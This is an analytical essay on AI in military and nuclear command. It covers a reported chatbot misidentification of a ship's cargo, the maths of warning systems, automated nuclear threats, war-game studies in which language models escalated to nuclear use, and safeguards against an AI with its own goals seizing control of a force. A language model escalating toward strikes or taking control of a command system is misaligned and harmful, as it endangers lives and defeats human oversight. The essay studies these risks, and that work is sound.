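The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any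 other report. It then circulated within the military.

According to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), commanders planned to intercept a ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when, just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN didn't name the officials or their office, and it couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

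One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment, and boarding a ship doesn't inevitably lead to war. The Pentagon didn't answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, hadn't commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The case is a useful test of the promises above, although it didn't involve nuclear command. People were involved at every step. An analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, commanders planned the operation, and armed personnel would have carried it out. The boarding would therefore have complied with a rule that required only human involvement.

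The people who stopped the operation examined the evidence behind the report, which they had time to do because ships move slowly. A missile warning would leave only a few minutes for the same check. This check would have been easier earlier if the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, or if a second analyst had read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

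### Is a human launch decision enough?

People who think it is enough to have a human make the final launch decision can point out that leaders have never seen raw warning data. Software has turned sensor readings into alarms for decades, and human safeguards have caught its mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A person can doubt a warning for a reason that no programmer thought of. A rule about the final decision is also simple enough for rivals to agree on without revealing how their systems work, and it leaves someone who can be held responsible.

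The Nuclear Threat Initiative article argues that such a rule is insufficient, because leaders may depend on AI assessments, or AI may speed up a crisis so much that they need it just to keep up. In either case, it argues, it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be. Petrov could reason about a simple count of missiles and knew that the system was new, but an officer who receives a polished assessment has less to question. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even experts often accept wrong advice.

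A system's accuracy can also mislead the person who has to decide. Suppose that a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests and fires, and mistakes 1 in 10,000 for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the system never misses one. Over 1,000 years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be

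1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

A president who heard that the system was 99.99% accurate might well assume the opposite.

The United States guards against this by looking for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. If the second sensor had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, both would be wrong 1 time in 100 million. That would produce about 0.01 false alarms in 1,000 years, and a confirmed alarm would be real about 99% of the time. If one AI program interpreted the data from both sensors, and 1% of its mistakes affected both readings, that would add about one false alarm in 1,000 years, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would fall to about 50%.

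These figures are invented, but the danger resembles what happened with the ship. The chatbot drew on both public information and intercepts to give one wrong answer, and a reader might have thought the two kinds of source confirmed each other. If governments use AI in warning, they should use a separate program to interpret each sensor, and officers should be able to see each result before they are combined.

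Supporters of AI in nuclear command also say that it would give leaders more time. If software cut the first assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president would have eight minutes to decide instead of six. In those two extra minutes, another adviser could join the call or radar data could arrive. This is a real benefit that doesn't require a machine to make any decision. But the procedure would have to reserve the time for the president, because planners could easily use it for something else, such as preparing more options.

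### Automatic threats

Advocates of automating launch itself argue that it would strengthen deterrence. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could let a machine ensure retaliation, as the Soviet Union considered doing with Perimeter. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington.

A government could also automate a nuclear threat to get its way in a crisis. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why this might work. When both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. Automating the threat makes it more believable because the leader can no longer back down.

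Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automating a nuclear threat affects responses to it in a survey experiment with British members of Parliament and the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems "incredibly dangerous" and present the result as a warning that governments may be tempted to build them.

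The experiment measured what people said about an imagined crisis. A real government would have to judge whether the automation existed, because a rival could claim to have it without building it. Real ministers would also have intelligence and advisers, and could make threats of their own.

Even if the effect is real, it could be a terrible bargain for the country making the threat. Suppose that an ordinary threat makes the other side back down 30% of the time, and that the leader carries it out in 2% of the remaining cases. The chance of nuclear use is

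0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4%

Suppose that automation doubles the success rate to 60%, but that the machine launches in 90% of the remaining cases. The chance becomes

0.4 × 0.9 = 36%

The threat works twice as often, but nuclear use is about 26 times as likely. The automated threat would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to keep the risk at 1.4%. The calculation leaves out launches caused by a malfunction or a false report that the other side had crossed the line.

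### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 turns, the model chose every country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from waiting and negotiating to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences.

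The researchers ran five models through three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and nuclear attacks occurred in rare cases. The GPT-4 version without the usual training was the most violent.

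A later test used newer models and began with a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and chose both a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

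The two tests used different scenarios, rules and available actions, so the difference between rare nuclear use in the first and near-universal use in the second doesn't show that newer models are more warlike. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and they all used the same design. A game with a winner may reward risks that a real leader would refuse.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall behavior resembled the experts', but their choices of particular actions differed. Describing the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths barely changed what the models did, so a model would poorly predict how a particular leader might act.

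None of these experiments can show how likely a real command system would be to start a nuclear war. No government has said it plans to put a chatbot in the president's place. Real systems would have different software, more restricted tasks and people checking the results. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

The results are more relevant to AI that advises. If a model tends toward escalation when time is short, it might rank a strike too high among the options it gives a president, who would still make the final choice. A government considering such a tool would need to test the exact version it plans to use under realistic deadlines, and test it again after every update.

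### Carrying nuclear safeguards over to military AI

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, asks whether nuclear safeguards could help control AI in the rest of the military. An army depends on thousands of people who usually obey but can question, delay or refuse an order. Torges argues that if autonomous systems that always obey replace them, anyone who gains control at the top could control the whole force, whether a hacker, an insider planning a coup or an AI system with goals of its own.

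Torges proposes three kinds of protection, all drawn from nuclear command:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which it checks with cryptographic codes.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and avoids a weakness that all of them share.
- **Soundness of command** checks whether the order itself should go ahead, for example by requiring a second party's consent or letting subordinates refuse illegal orders.

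Containment greatly reduces the chance of losing most of a force at once, but a flaw shared by every system limits the benefit. Suppose one system controls 1,000 drones and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. Dividing the drones among ten independent systems, each controlling 100 drones and having the same 1% chance of compromise, raises the chance of losing at least one group to 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096) but lowers the chance of losing more than half the force to about 1 in 5 billion. If all ten run the same AI model, and an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in it, the chance of losing everything is at least 1 in 1,000. That is still ten times better than having one system, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw.

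The comparison between nuclear weapons and drones has limits. Governments can require several people and a special code for each nuclear launch because they haven't used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but drones may fire many times a day. A second party could approve the start of a campaign or the use of a large share of the force, but probably not each shot. An attacker could then try to keep every action just below the threshold for approval.

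Torges argues that leaders have good reasons to adopt the first two protections, which keep control in their hands, but often resist the third because it constrains them. The history of nuclear control mostly supports this, with two qualifications.

| Control | Whom it constrained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks in Europe, 1962 | Field commanders and allies | Kennedy ordered them after the Joint Chiefs had objected |
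| Unlock codes held outside Minuteman launch centers, 1977 | Launch crews | Strategic Air Command accepted them when they allowed it to cut staff |
| Dual keys for Thor, 1958 | The US president and the British prime minister | Both governments agreed |
| British key for cruise missiles, 1983 | The US president | British ministers decided not to ask for one |
| Certification of a first strike by two cabinet members | The US president | Scholars proposed it, but presidents still have sole authority |

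American presidents have approved locks and codes that control everyone below them but have kept sole authority to order a launch. Nuclear procedures are therefore a good source of ideas for Torges's first two protections but a much poorer one for the third.

Leaders accept a second party's veto when they need something from that party. The United States needed European bases for Thor, which couldn't have reached the Soviet Union from America. In Bosnia, NATO accepted the UN's key when peacekeepers on the ground were vulnerable to reprisals. A legislature might have similar leverage over military AI because it controls funding, but it would have to use it before the armed forces came to depend on the systems.

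The first two protections can also meet resistance, usually from the officers they constrain. The Joint Chiefs distrusted coded locks, and the Navy kept its submarines free of outside codes for decades. A president's support may therefore not be enough to get similar controls into AI systems. The armed services would also have to see some benefit in them, as they did when locks made it easier to disperse weapons.

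If an AI system were allowed to refuse illegal orders, somebody would have to decide what counts as illegal and write it into the system, and whoever could change those instructions could also remove the refusal. A system that refused too readily could block a lawful order in an emergency. Human officers make such mistakes too, but thousands of officers are unlikely to make the same one at once.

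### Reviewing systems that keep changing

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to hold regular fail-safe reviews, like the one Congress ordered in 2022, and to consider AI in them. The group argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that testing can adequately validate the technology. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

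Reviewers could start by tracing the information a president would see in a warning back to its sources and marking every point where AI had selected, combined or rewritten it. This would reveal uses of AI outside the command system, such as the chatbot in the ship case, which they would miss if they checked only launch equipment.

The first two American fail-safe reviews were about 30 years apart, while developers now replace leading AI models within months. Occasional reviews would therefore need an additional rule requiring a new check whenever someone changed a model that contributes to warning or planning.

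Two articles in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* address the dangers of using AI in nuclear weapons operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between countries must turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The other article is *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*.

A human decision is a formality unless the person has evidence from a source other than the AI, enough time to examine it, and a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the AI's software. A government could test all three in drills. Showing a rival that it had done so would be harder, because satellites can't reveal what software a command post runs, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect it.

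The United States and China could at least explain their rules to each other. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each country could use it to describe which steps in its warning process always require a person, and to ask about an incident before acting on an AI system's interpretation of it. In the case of the Chinese ship, Beijing might not have answered a question about the cargo honestly, but preparing the question would have given someone a reason to read the manifest.
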